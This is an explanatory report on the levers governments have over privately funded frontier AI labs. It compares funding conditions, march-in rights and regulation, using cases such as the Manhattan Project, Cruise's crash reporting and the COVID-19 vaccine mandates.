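# Safety oversight of frontier AI when private investors, not the state, pay for it

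## Who pays for frontier AI, and why does it matter for safety?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models with money from investors and customers. These companies are known as frontier labs. Private funding is unusual for a technology that governments regard as dangerous or strategically decisive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the state's small role in AI development as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The comparison holds for nuclear weapons and space exploration, but it is shaky for telecommunications in the United States, where AT&T, a regulated private company, ran most of the telephone network for much of the twentieth century.

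The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, is the clearest case of the older arrangement. The US Army ran it from 1942. The government spent about $2 billion on it, over $30 billion in today's prices, and owned the sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with the uranium and plutonium produced there. Private organisations did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But they all worked for the government, which paid the bills, chose the goal, set the secrecy rules and could end the job. A contractor who disliked the Army's terms had no other backer. Technology is state-built when it is developed in government facilities or by contractors whose work the government pays for and directs.

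In late 2026, by contrast, Anthropic decides which models to train and owns their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than twice the whole cost of the Manhattan Project. A government that objected to Anthropic's next model could not stop it by refusing to fund it.

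### Four roles for a government

A government can relate to a technology in four ways. As a funder, it pays for development before a working product exists. As a customer, it buys the product or the use of it. As a regulator, it makes legally binding rules for developers, whether or not it pays them. As an owner, it holds the developer, or the facilities and their output, and makes the decisions that shareholders and managers would otherwise make.

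A funder and a customer can both make demands by threatening to withhold their money, but losing a sole funder stops a project, while losing one customer among many only reduces the developer's revenue. A funding lever is a demand that a government can enforce because it can withhold or withdraw its money. Its strength depends on how easily the recipient could replace that money, which is what funding dependence refers to. A regulatory lever is a demand that a government can enforce by law. It does not depend on the recipient's finances, although a rich company can afford a longer fight in court.

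One government often holds several roles at once. At Hanford, the Army was funder, customer and owner. In 2026 the US government buys AI services from the labs for the Pentagon, among other agencies, and tests their models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June the government set up a voluntary 30-day process through which labs can give officials access to new models before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the government as an evaluator, early user, cybersecurity coordinator and security partner of the labs that does not own or operate them. But the government has moved slightly closer to ownership. The administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the labs.

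The overlap makes evidence hard to interpret. When a lab lets officials test a model, it may be acting out of conviction, fear of a law, or a desire to keep a contract. These motives look the same from outside, but some would hold up better than others under pressure.

The legal scholar Terence Daintith, writing about British economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished two ways a state can rule. *Imperium* is rule by law, in which the state issues commands and punishes those who disobey. When the state instead uses its wealth, attaching conditions to grants, loans or contracts, Daintith called it *dominium*. One of his cases was the pay policy of the late 1970s, when the Labour government wanted employers to keep wage rises under a limit. No statute made the limit compulsory, so ministers withheld contracts and discretionary aid from firms that broke it. When Ford exceeded the limit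 in 1978 and ministers moved to penalise it, the House of Commons voted against the sanctions and the government dropped them.

Daintith worried on constitutional grounds that dominium lets ministers make policy by private bargain, without the debate and judicial scrutiny that legislation attracts. The same feature appeals to someone who wants safety rules quickly, because a paying government can write a new requirement into its next contract without waiting for a legislature. However, a firm that wants nothing from the state can ignore the requirement.

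In *The Tools of Government* (1983), the political scientist Christopher Hood identified four resources that governments use. "Authority" is the legal power to demand, forbid and permit, and "treasure" is money and whatever can be exchanged like money. These two correspond roughly to Daintith's pair. "Organisation" is the state's own stock of people, buildings and equipment, and "nodality" is a central place in the flow of information, from which a government sees things that others do not.

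Organisation and nodality matter more for AI than one might expect. A government that pays for a technology and runs the facilities usually also gets staff who understand the work (organisation) and a good view of what is happening (nodality). The Army ran Los Alamos, so it didn't need a reporting law to learn what the scientists there had found. When others provide the funding, the government loses the influence that comes with paying, and it may also have few engineers who understand the technology and little information about its development.

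### How the money moved

Private money overtook public money in American research long before the current AI boom. The federal government paid for 67% of US research and development (R&D) in 1964 and 18% in 2022, while the share paid by business rose from 31% to 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Business has paid the larger share every year since 1980. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates the federal share for 2024 at about 19%, or $148 billion of $792 billion in constant 2017 dollars.

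The federal share of R&D funding fell because business funding grew much faster, even though federal funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars. The figures on who did the federally funded work are more useful for judging the state's control over companies. Businesses carried out about 57% of it in 1964, worth some $45 billion, but only about 19% in 2024, worth $28 billion. Most of the rest now goes to universities and the government's own laboratories. So the kind of arrangement that gave the state its hold over DuPont, paying a company to develop something, has shrunk in absolute as well as relative terms.

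The change came later in AI computing and took only a few years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems, found that governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the rest was under mixed ownership. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports the same rise in the private share, but it uses the same data, so its report is not independent confirmation.

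These shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of all systems that fit its definition, and a single large addition could shift the totals. The true private share is probably higher than the dataset shows, since governments tend to publicise their supercomputers and companies often keep quiet about theirs.

Private companies have also overtaken governments in building the most powerful individual machines. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which cost about $200 million and stood at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a creation of the Manhattan Project. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of Colossus's performance. No government system had cost more than about $600 million.

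Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments outside the United States support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15% of the chipmaker Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes elsewhere that even these appear to belong mostly to companies.

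*Trends in AI Supercomputers* argues that governments may struggle to follow what models can do because companies now run the leading systems and publish less about their research. It adds that governments increasingly lack data on how much computing power their own countries contain. One remedy it considers is legally requiring companies to report their largest systems. In Hood's scheme, a government would then be using authority to recover information it once had because it owned the machines.

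The labs' finances show how little they need public R&D money. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported both figures from the securities filing that the company amended on November 2. The spending commitments extend over many years, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

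US federal agencies together committed $194.2 billion to R&D in fiscal 2024, according to NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* (2026). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the coming year is more than a third of that total, which covers every field, including weapons and medicine. Much of Anthropic's capacity will serve customers rather than research, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing scale.

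OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article also cautions that the two companies have counted revenue differently. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, unchanged over two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

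The labs still depend heavily on other people's money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter even with that revenue, and OpenAI continues to raise capital. But too little of that money comes from the government for the threat of withdrawing it to determine what they build.

### The public research underneath

Private AI rests on research that taxpayers funded. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work at the University of Massachusetts on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Canadian public money helped sustain Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks in the 2000s, when the approach was out of fashion. The state still pays for much early-stage research. The federal government funded 34% of basic and applied research in the United States in 2022, down from 45% in 2010, according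 to NCSES. Its share is smaller in development, the stage at which companies turn known methods into products.

In practice, this history gives the public very little claim over the results. A condition of funding is a rule that binds a recipient only because it accepted public money, usually for the length of the project. The recipients here were mostly universities, and most of those projects ended long ago. They mainly produced published ideas, which anyone may use and no agency can recall. Funders enforce conditions by being able to withhold the next payment, and there is no next grant to withhold from a frontier lab.

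Patents are a partial exception. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can own what they invent with federal money, but the government keeps a licence to use the invention. It can also make the owner license the invention to others in certain circumstances, a power known as march-in that no agency exercised in the law's first four decades. March-in would suit frontier AI poorly anyway, because a government would want to control the model's weights, which the company trained at its own expense and keeps secret. Some of the decisive ideas also came from private research, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

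The Army could tell the Manhattan Project's contractors where to work, whom to talk to, what to work on next and when to stop. A legislature could impose some of those demands on a private lab by statute, though this would take time and probably lead to litigation. Others may have no good legal equivalent. It is hard to picture a law that orders a company's best researchers to leave a product and work on a particular safety problem. There may also be gains, because a law reaches every developer in its territory, including one that would never have accepted public money, and because a government that is not paying for a project has less stake in its success. The question to ask of the evidence is therefore which safety demands become impossible, harder or easier when the state does not pay.

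## What can a government demand when it pays?

A government that pays for a project can make demands before, during and after the work. Its main options, in roughly the order they arise, are to choose the recipient, specify the design, set safety conditions, pay by milestone, audit, claim rights in the results, stop the work, and bar the recipient from future money. Few projects face all eight. US officials usually have more say over design in a procurement contract, which buys something the government wants, than in a grant, which supports work the recipient has proposed.

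### The levers in order

An agency has the most freedom before it commits any money. It can ask applicants for research plans and safety records, and it can turn down a project that looks dangerous without proving that anyone broke a rule. Competitions for research grants often include merit review, in which experts, some from outside government, assess the applications. Officials therefore learn about work long before it produces results, including work they decide not to fund. But a rejected applicant can still go ahead with the project using other funding.

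Next, a buyer can control the design. It can require a second shut-off valve, forbid a material, or reject drawings before anyone builds from them. This is the cheapest stage at which to remove a hazard, provided the government employs engineers who can spot it. Dictating the design also moves responsibility onto the state. The Yearsley doctrine, named after a 1940 Supreme Court case, shields contractors from liability for work that the government lawfully authorised and directed, according to Oyez, an online archive of the Court's cases. Someone injured by the product may then be unable to sue the company, and the company has less reason to point out a fault in the government's plans.

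Safety conditions govern how people do the work. An award can require recipients to get a committee's approval before an experiment begins, report accidents promptly, or give inspectors access. Biosafety rules on US research grants work this way, and so do many rules on experiments with human volunteers. These conditions let officials see hazards as they arise and hold up a risky step until someone has reviewed it.

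Paying by milestone lets officials check progress at set dates and end a failing project before they have paid the full amount. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay the company Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to develop a vehicle that could supply the International Space Station, in instalments that depended on technical and financial targets. When the company failed to raise enough private capital, NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid about $32 million. But recipients concentrate on whatever triggers the next payment. If a first flight triggers a payment and a safety test does not, the test is the part most likely to be delayed.

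Audit rights let officials examine accounts and test records during the work and for some years afterwards. Without them, the government must rely on the recipient's own reports. The False Claims Act strengthens audits by penalising anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. It covers a request for money if the government provided "any portion" of the funds, according to Oyez's summary of a case about school internet subsidies. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so an engineer might sue a company that billed for safety tests it never ran.

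The government can claim rights in the results of work it pays for. A contract may entitle it to technical data, which officials can use to check a product themselves or hand the job to another supplier. The government's Bayh-Dole licence to use inventions it funded is irrevocable and already paid for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. These rights outlast the funding, but they don't let the government stop the owner from using the invention.

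The power to stop work is the bluntest one a government funder has, and it can be very effective against a recipient that depends on public money. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The following month, the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on human subjects. It let research resume within days, after the university submitted a plan to correct its review procedures. The office could not have used this power against a privately funded clinic with the same faults.

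Government contracts usually allow "termination for convenience", which lets the buyer end the work without alleging fault. Grants give agencies less room. Current rules let an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", where the law permits. The second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, often by invoking this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Stone's *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (2026) reports that the Education Department alone ended more than $2 billion of grants in 2025 while the work was under way, and that courts often objected.

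In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed letting agencies terminate a grant whenever they judge that doing so is in their interest. The law firm Wiley's alert *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* describes this as deliberately modelled on termination for convenience. The proposal would also let agencies suspend grants for up to 90 days, and would have senior appointees check new awards against the president's priorities. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 bars OMB from finalising the rule until December 11, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Some agencies are nonetheless moving to write parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

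Finally, an agency can debar an organisation for fraud or a serious failure to perform, which normally excludes it from new awards across the federal government for up to three years. Debarment gives officials no new information about the work and does not stop privately funded work. It deters only organisations that expect to want federal money again.

### The power depends on consent

Most of these demands bind a recipient because it agreed to them in exchange for money. It will agree only if the deal, conditions included, leaves it better off than its best alternative. If the money is worth V to the recipient and the best alternative is worth A, the funder can impose conditions that cost the recipient at most V − A in total.

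A university that receives $300 million a year in federal grants, and could replace $50 million of that from foundations and companies, would accept up to $250 million in compliance costs before refusing the grants. A firm that earns $20 million from a government contract, and could earn $15 million by putting the same staff on private work, would accept only $5 million. The firm's contract is worth a fifteenth of the university's grants, but the government can demand only a fiftieth as much from it. The firm's overall size doesn't change this limit. A company with $50 billion in revenue would also give up the contract at $5 million if it had the same alternative.

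The example treats a dollar of grant money as worth a dollar to the university. But most of the money goes to the research itself, so V is what the university would give up to keep that research going, which may be less than $300 million. Besides paperwork and equipment, compliance costs include delay, lost secrecy and the irritation of being told what to do, which some recipients care about more than money.

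All the conditions on an award count towards the same limit. If the reporting and security requirements in the firm's contract already cost it $3 million, only $2 million is left for safety testing. A government that attaches conditions for many unrelated policies therefore has less bargaining power for safety. Agencies may also settle for less than the maximum, because an agency that needs the work done loses too if the recipient rejects the terms.

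Unreliable funding also lowers the limit. Suppose the university thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government will cancel its grants even if it follows every rule. If it has to pay its compliance costs in advance, and could still raise the $50 million after a cancellation, the most it will accept in compliance costs falls from $250 million to $200 million. Broad termination powers like those in OMB's proposal let officials stop dangerous work faster, but they also make the money less valuable to recipients who follow the rules.

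The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, seems to have reached the limit of what it could demand when it put a "reasonable price" clause in its cooperative research agreements with companies from fiscal 1990 to 1995. Under the clause, a company that took an exclusive licence to sell a resulting product could have to show that the price bore a reasonable relationship to the public investment and the public's health needs. NIH dropped the clause after a steep decline in the willingness of companies and researchers to collaborate, according to Research!America's *Bayh Dole FAQ* (2024). The clause plausibly caused the decline, because drug companies could do research without NIH and keep control of their prices. But the timing doesn't prove that it did, and Research!America is an advocacy group for medical research.

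### Legal limits on funding conditions

US courts treat a funding condition largely as an offer that the recipient may refuse. In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a 1984 law that told the transportation secretary to withhold some highway money from states where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, had sued. The Court held that Congress could encourage a national drinking age by attaching a condition to its money, so it did not decide whether Congress could have imposed one directly.

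Under the ruling, a condition must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state it clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. It must also relate to the federal interest in the programme and not induce states to do something unconstitutional. The Court added that an offer could be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion", but found no compulsion in this case because South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of certain highway funds.

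Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in *South Dakota v. Dole* because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building roads. But she accepted that when Congress pays for a highway, "it is entitled to insist that the highway be a safe one" (National Constitution Center, *South Dakota v. Dole*). Even her narrower test therefore supports safety rules for the funded project itself. Rules for a recipient's other activities are harder cases.

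In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found an offer of federal money coercive. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered. Chief Justice John Roberts compared spending laws to contracts, which are legitimate if a state accepts the terms "voluntarily and knowingly". He called this offer "a gun to the head" (excerpted in the UNC School of Government's *Case Discussion Example*). The Court let the government withhold the new money from states that refused to expand Medicaid, but not their existing Medicaid money.

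The threatened money made up about 10% of an average state's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* notes that Roberts did not say how much less would be acceptable, and that few federal programmes come close to Medicaid in size. The Court stepped in where, in the bargaining formula, V was enormous and A was close to zero, so the law on coercion restrains the funder where its bargaining power is greatest. However, the ruling rested on the constitutional position of the states, so a company could not simply make the same argument.

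Private recipients have a different protection, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, which the Court applied in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, provided that they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because taking a position would make it harder to work with prostitutes on preventing infection. They challenged the policy requirement, and the Court struck it down.

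The opinion, on FindLaw, starts from the general rule that a party that dislikes a condition can decline the money. Roberts then distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from those that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". Nobody challenged the ban on spending federal money to promote prostitution, which defined what the government was paying for. The required policy reached outside the program, because an organisation could not hold one belief while spending federal money and the opposite belief the rest of the time. Roberts conceded that "the line is hardly clear". According to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the Court allowed the government in 2020 to apply the same requirement to the groups' foreign affiliates, reasoning that they have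 no First Amendment rights.

An agency that funded an AI model could therefore require the developer to test that model and report accidents, if Congress had authorized the agency to set such terms. It could probably also require the same tests on models the developer trained with private money, since testing is mostly conduct rather than speech, though a court would examine that requirement more closely. A requirement to endorse the government's view of AI risk would probably fail. These distinctions have little practical effect on a company with plenty of private money, because it can turn down the award.

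### March-in rights

Funding gives a government little leverage once the money has been paid out, but the march-in right in the Bayh-Dole Act looks like an exception. The agency that funded an invention can order its owner to license it to others, and can issue the licence itself if the owner refuses. The right also applies to a company that holds an exclusive licence from a university, even if the company never took a federal grant.

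The agency must first establish at least one of four grounds: (1) the owner has failed to take effective steps to bring the invention into practical use; (2) the owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need; (3) they are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations; or (4) an exclusive licensee has broken its duty to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained the required agreement to manufacture there.

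No agency had ever used the power as of February 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price*. Agencies had received about a dozen petitions since 1980 and declined them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. According to the petitions, three of its patents came from research at the University of California under federal grants. The health department refused in March 2023, saying that the drug was already widely available to patients and that marching in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and how little time the patents had left.

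Part of the explanation is that an agency has to trace an invention back to a particular grant, and some patents omit their federal funding or describe it wrongly. Products also often combine several patents, and an agency can march in only on the ones it funded. GAO cites a study of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, only 18 of which relied entirely on patents that disclosed federal support.

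Fear of driving away future partners can also hold a government back. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published draft guidance under which agencies could count a high price as a reason to march in. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported the draft, but all 52 from universities opposed it, and many of those warned that companies would stop licensing university inventions. Some officials in the agencies that helped write the draft shared this concern. As of December 2025 NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree.

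Several people GAO interviewed said that the march-in right, though unused, gives the government useful leverage to get inventions onto the market. This is hard to check, because when an owner gives way early, there is no march-in case to count. The right has also never been tested in court, so neither side can be sure how a contested case would end.

In August 2025 the Trump administration came closer to using march-in. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University, which was already in a wider dispute with the administration, accusing it of breaching its obligations on federally funded research. His department would begin licensing Harvard's patents to third parties and take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not reported on time, according to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions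 of dollars. Six months later, GAO still recorded no use of march-in by any agency. Lutnick's plan faced a legal obstacle, because the power belongs to the agency that funded the invention, and most of Harvard's federal research money came from the health department rather than Commerce.

A more basic limitation is that an agency could not use march-in to withdraw an invention it thought was too dangerous, because the power only allows licensing more people to make it. The health or safety ground is meant for cases where the public cannot get enough of something useful. NIST's draft gave the examples of respiratory masks and water purification equipment in a public health emergency.

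## What can a government demand when it only regulates?

A regulator can order a dangerous product off the market no matter who paid to develop it, which an agency could not do using march-in rights. The regulator does not need the company's consent, but it does need a statute that covers the case, and it may have to wait years for one.

### From statute to penalty

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled and largely funded, went through almost every stage of the process. It began with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which lets the transportation secretary regulate vehicles and their equipment through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In June 2021 NHTSA used its power to demand information and ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*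 with Cruise, the 2023 version of the rule required a company to report within a day of learning of a crash and again on the tenth day, with a written account of what happened before, during and after it. Congress had not foreseen driverless taxis in 1966, but the power to demand reports was broad enough to cover them.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging, and the part of their video that showed it failed to play. They sent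 NHTSA the full video later that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports of October 3 and October 11 and didn't correct the record until November 3.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on October 16. Three weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records. In September 2024 the company accepted a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reports, and in November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years but could revive it if Cruise broke the terms. California's utilities commission had already fined the company $112,500 over the same crash, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

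These fines total about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that GM spent on Cruise. Losing its licence hurt the company far more. California's motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise then suspended driverless operations across the country, Fortune (2024) reported. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. A private funder therefore made the decision that closed Cruise, although losing the licence had probably made the business harder to justify.

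### The forms of regulation

Under premarket approval, a company cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Drug companies work under this rule, but American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA has to find any fault afterwards. A drug company that withholds evidence therefore delays its own sales, while a carmaker that does so can keep selling.

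A licence is permission to carry on an activity, and officials can suspend or withdraw it if the holder proves unsafe. California used a licence to control Cruise's taxi service without having to decide whether the car itself was fit for sale.

Performance standards set a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. A crash standard, for example, can limit the force on a test dummy without saying how to build the car. This leaves room for better designs, but it works only if someone can measure the result reliably. Where that is difficult, a regulator may require a particular precaution instead. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes employers fit devices that stop heavy machinery from starting while someone cleans or repairs it. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that OSHA credited this rule with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel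 companies between 1990 and 1997. The figure is OSHA's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the mills may explain part of the fall.

Disclosure duties require firms to report facts to the regulator or the public. They do not stop any activity by themselves, but they can trigger stronger measures. NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation after two crash reports that companies had to file and two public reports of cars getting too close to pedestrians. Inspection lets officials check such reports and find hazards that nobody has reported. Federal inspectors visit every American mine at least twice a year, and their agency told GAO that inspection findings help it write better standards.

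A recall removes or repairs a product already in use. Cruise could repair its cars with a software update because it operated all of them. An AI lab could withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Under liability law, a firm must compensate people it has wrongfully harmed, even if no agency has acted. News outlets reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total fines. The prospect of such payments gives firms a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. However, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent to disasters that would cost more than the firm is worth.

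### What makes a firm comply

A statute binds even firms that want no public money. A firm can avoid the statute by leaving the country, but it may then lose access to that country's market.

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime suggests how much a regulator can demand. A firm that cares only about money will comply if compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a safety test costs $10 million and the regulator catches one in five firms that skip it, the penalty must exceed $50 million.

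Delay can make the necessary penalty much larger. If the same test holds up a product for a month and costs the firm $500 million in lost sales, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion. Few safety statutes allow fines of that size, so a regulator facing a rich firm may need the power to stop sales or withdraw a licence. Inspection also helps, since it raises the chance of catching a violation. The model leaves out reputation and conscience, which lead many firms to obey rules they could profitably break.

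A legislature can also make an unsafe act a crime, with penalties that may fall on managers as well as the company. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a manager sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. A grant recipient that breaks a safety condition has usually only broken the terms of its award, though it can be prosecuted if it lies to the government.

### Delay, missing information and the courts

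GAO examined 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public step to the final rule. A standard for scaffolds on construction sites took 19 years.

OSHA must show that each affected industry has the technology to comply with a standard, and can afford to, before it can issue one. Its staff visit worksites to gather the facts, but usually without using their inspection powers, so they need the employer's permission to enter. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Larger rules may also need a panel of small businesses and a scientific peer review. OSHA then publishes a proposal, takes comments and holds hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses. After OSHA issues the final rule, opponents have 60 days to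 challenge it in court.

Defenders of the process told GAO that this deliberation balances workers' protection against the burden on employers. But delay also leads to avoidable deaths. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health and labour policy, about an exposure limit first recommended in 1974 that OSHA had still not adopted. OSHA estimated that the limit would prevent 60 deaths a year, and the witness used that figure to project nearly 2,500 avoidable deaths by 2015.

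Congress can shorten the wait. Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines set by Congress or the courts, and those nine took 55 months on average. Laws also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of them. OSHA may not be typical of other agencies, and GAO's figures end in 2010.

A rule can also fail because an agency moves too fast. The quickest of the 58 standards took about 15 months and covered hundreds of toxic substances. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk and that each limit was feasible. Congress cancelled another standard, on injuries from repetitive or strenuous work, after OSHA had spent more than eight years on it.

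Regulators also depend on information that firms hold. In the Cruise investigation, NHTSA analysed 2,759 incident reports that the company had selected. The agency got much more detail through the *Consent Order*, reached with Cruise almost a year after the crash. For two years, the company had to report every 90 days on its mileage in each zip code, its software changes, the tests it used to judge safety, and known traffic violations, including those police had not ticketed. It also had to meet officials every quarter. A government funder could have asked for all of this before the first car went on the road.

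### The vaccination mandates

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the closest thing to a controlled comparison between funding and regulation. In autumn 2021, the Biden administration tried three legal routes to get American workers vaccinated: it regulated large employers directly, attached a condition to public health insurance payments, and put a clause in federal contracts.

The rules for employers and health facilities came out on November 5, 2021, as emergency measures without the usual public comment beforehand. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on both.

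OSHA's employer rule required about 84 million workers at firms with at least 100 employees to be vaccinated or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The Court blocked the rule six to three in *NFIB v. OSHA*, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* explains. The majority said Congress had empowered OSHA to set workplace safety standards, whereas COVID-19 was a risk people faced everywhere. It also applied the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to use powers of vast economic and political significance. OSHA could still have targeted jobs with a special risk of infection. The dissenters thought the rule fitted the statute's words about "grave danger" from "new hazards", and cited OSHA's estimate that it would save over 6,500 lives in six months.

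Under the second rule, health facilities had to have their staff vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions, to receive money from Medicare or Medicaid. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The Court allowed the rule by five votes to four in *Biden v. Missouri*. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the majority relied on a law that lets the health secretary set conditions for the health and safety of patients in participating facilities. The majority noted that these facilities had always had to meet conditions on safe care, including on their workers' qualifications and duties. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the statute's scattered provisions did not clearly authorise the government to make 10 million health workers get vaccinated.

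The funding condition therefore survived even though it was stricter, with no option for workers to take tests instead. But the two cases differed in more than the source of the government's power. The funding condition covered far fewer people, many of whom cared for vulnerable patients, and the statute behind it mentioned patients' health. In both cases the majority asked what Congress had authorised. The *Biden v. Missouri* majority did not rest its decision on hospitals' freedom to refuse the money, which few could have afforded to do.

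Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh changed sides between the two cases, according to Law & Crime's *Roberts, Kavanaugh Provide Swing Votes*. Of the other seven justices, three voted for the government both times and four voted against it. Both rulings were provisional. *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) let the rule take effect while appeals continued, and the appeals court later lifted the Missouri injunction, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022). OSHA withdrew its emergency rule within two weeks of losing, so that case never reached a final judgment on the merits.

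The vaccine mandate for federal contractors shows that a government can pay a company and still lack the authority to impose a condition on it. President Biden's order of September 9, 2021, required most new service contracts to include a clause mandating vaccination for people working on the contract and anyone who shared their workplace. He relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets presidents set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Three federal appeals courts, for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, upheld orders blocking the mandate because Biden had probably exceeded his powers. The Ninth Circuit sided with him in April 2023 (Mayer Brown, *In Conflict with Earlier Decisions from 5th, 6th, and 11th Circuits*, 2023).

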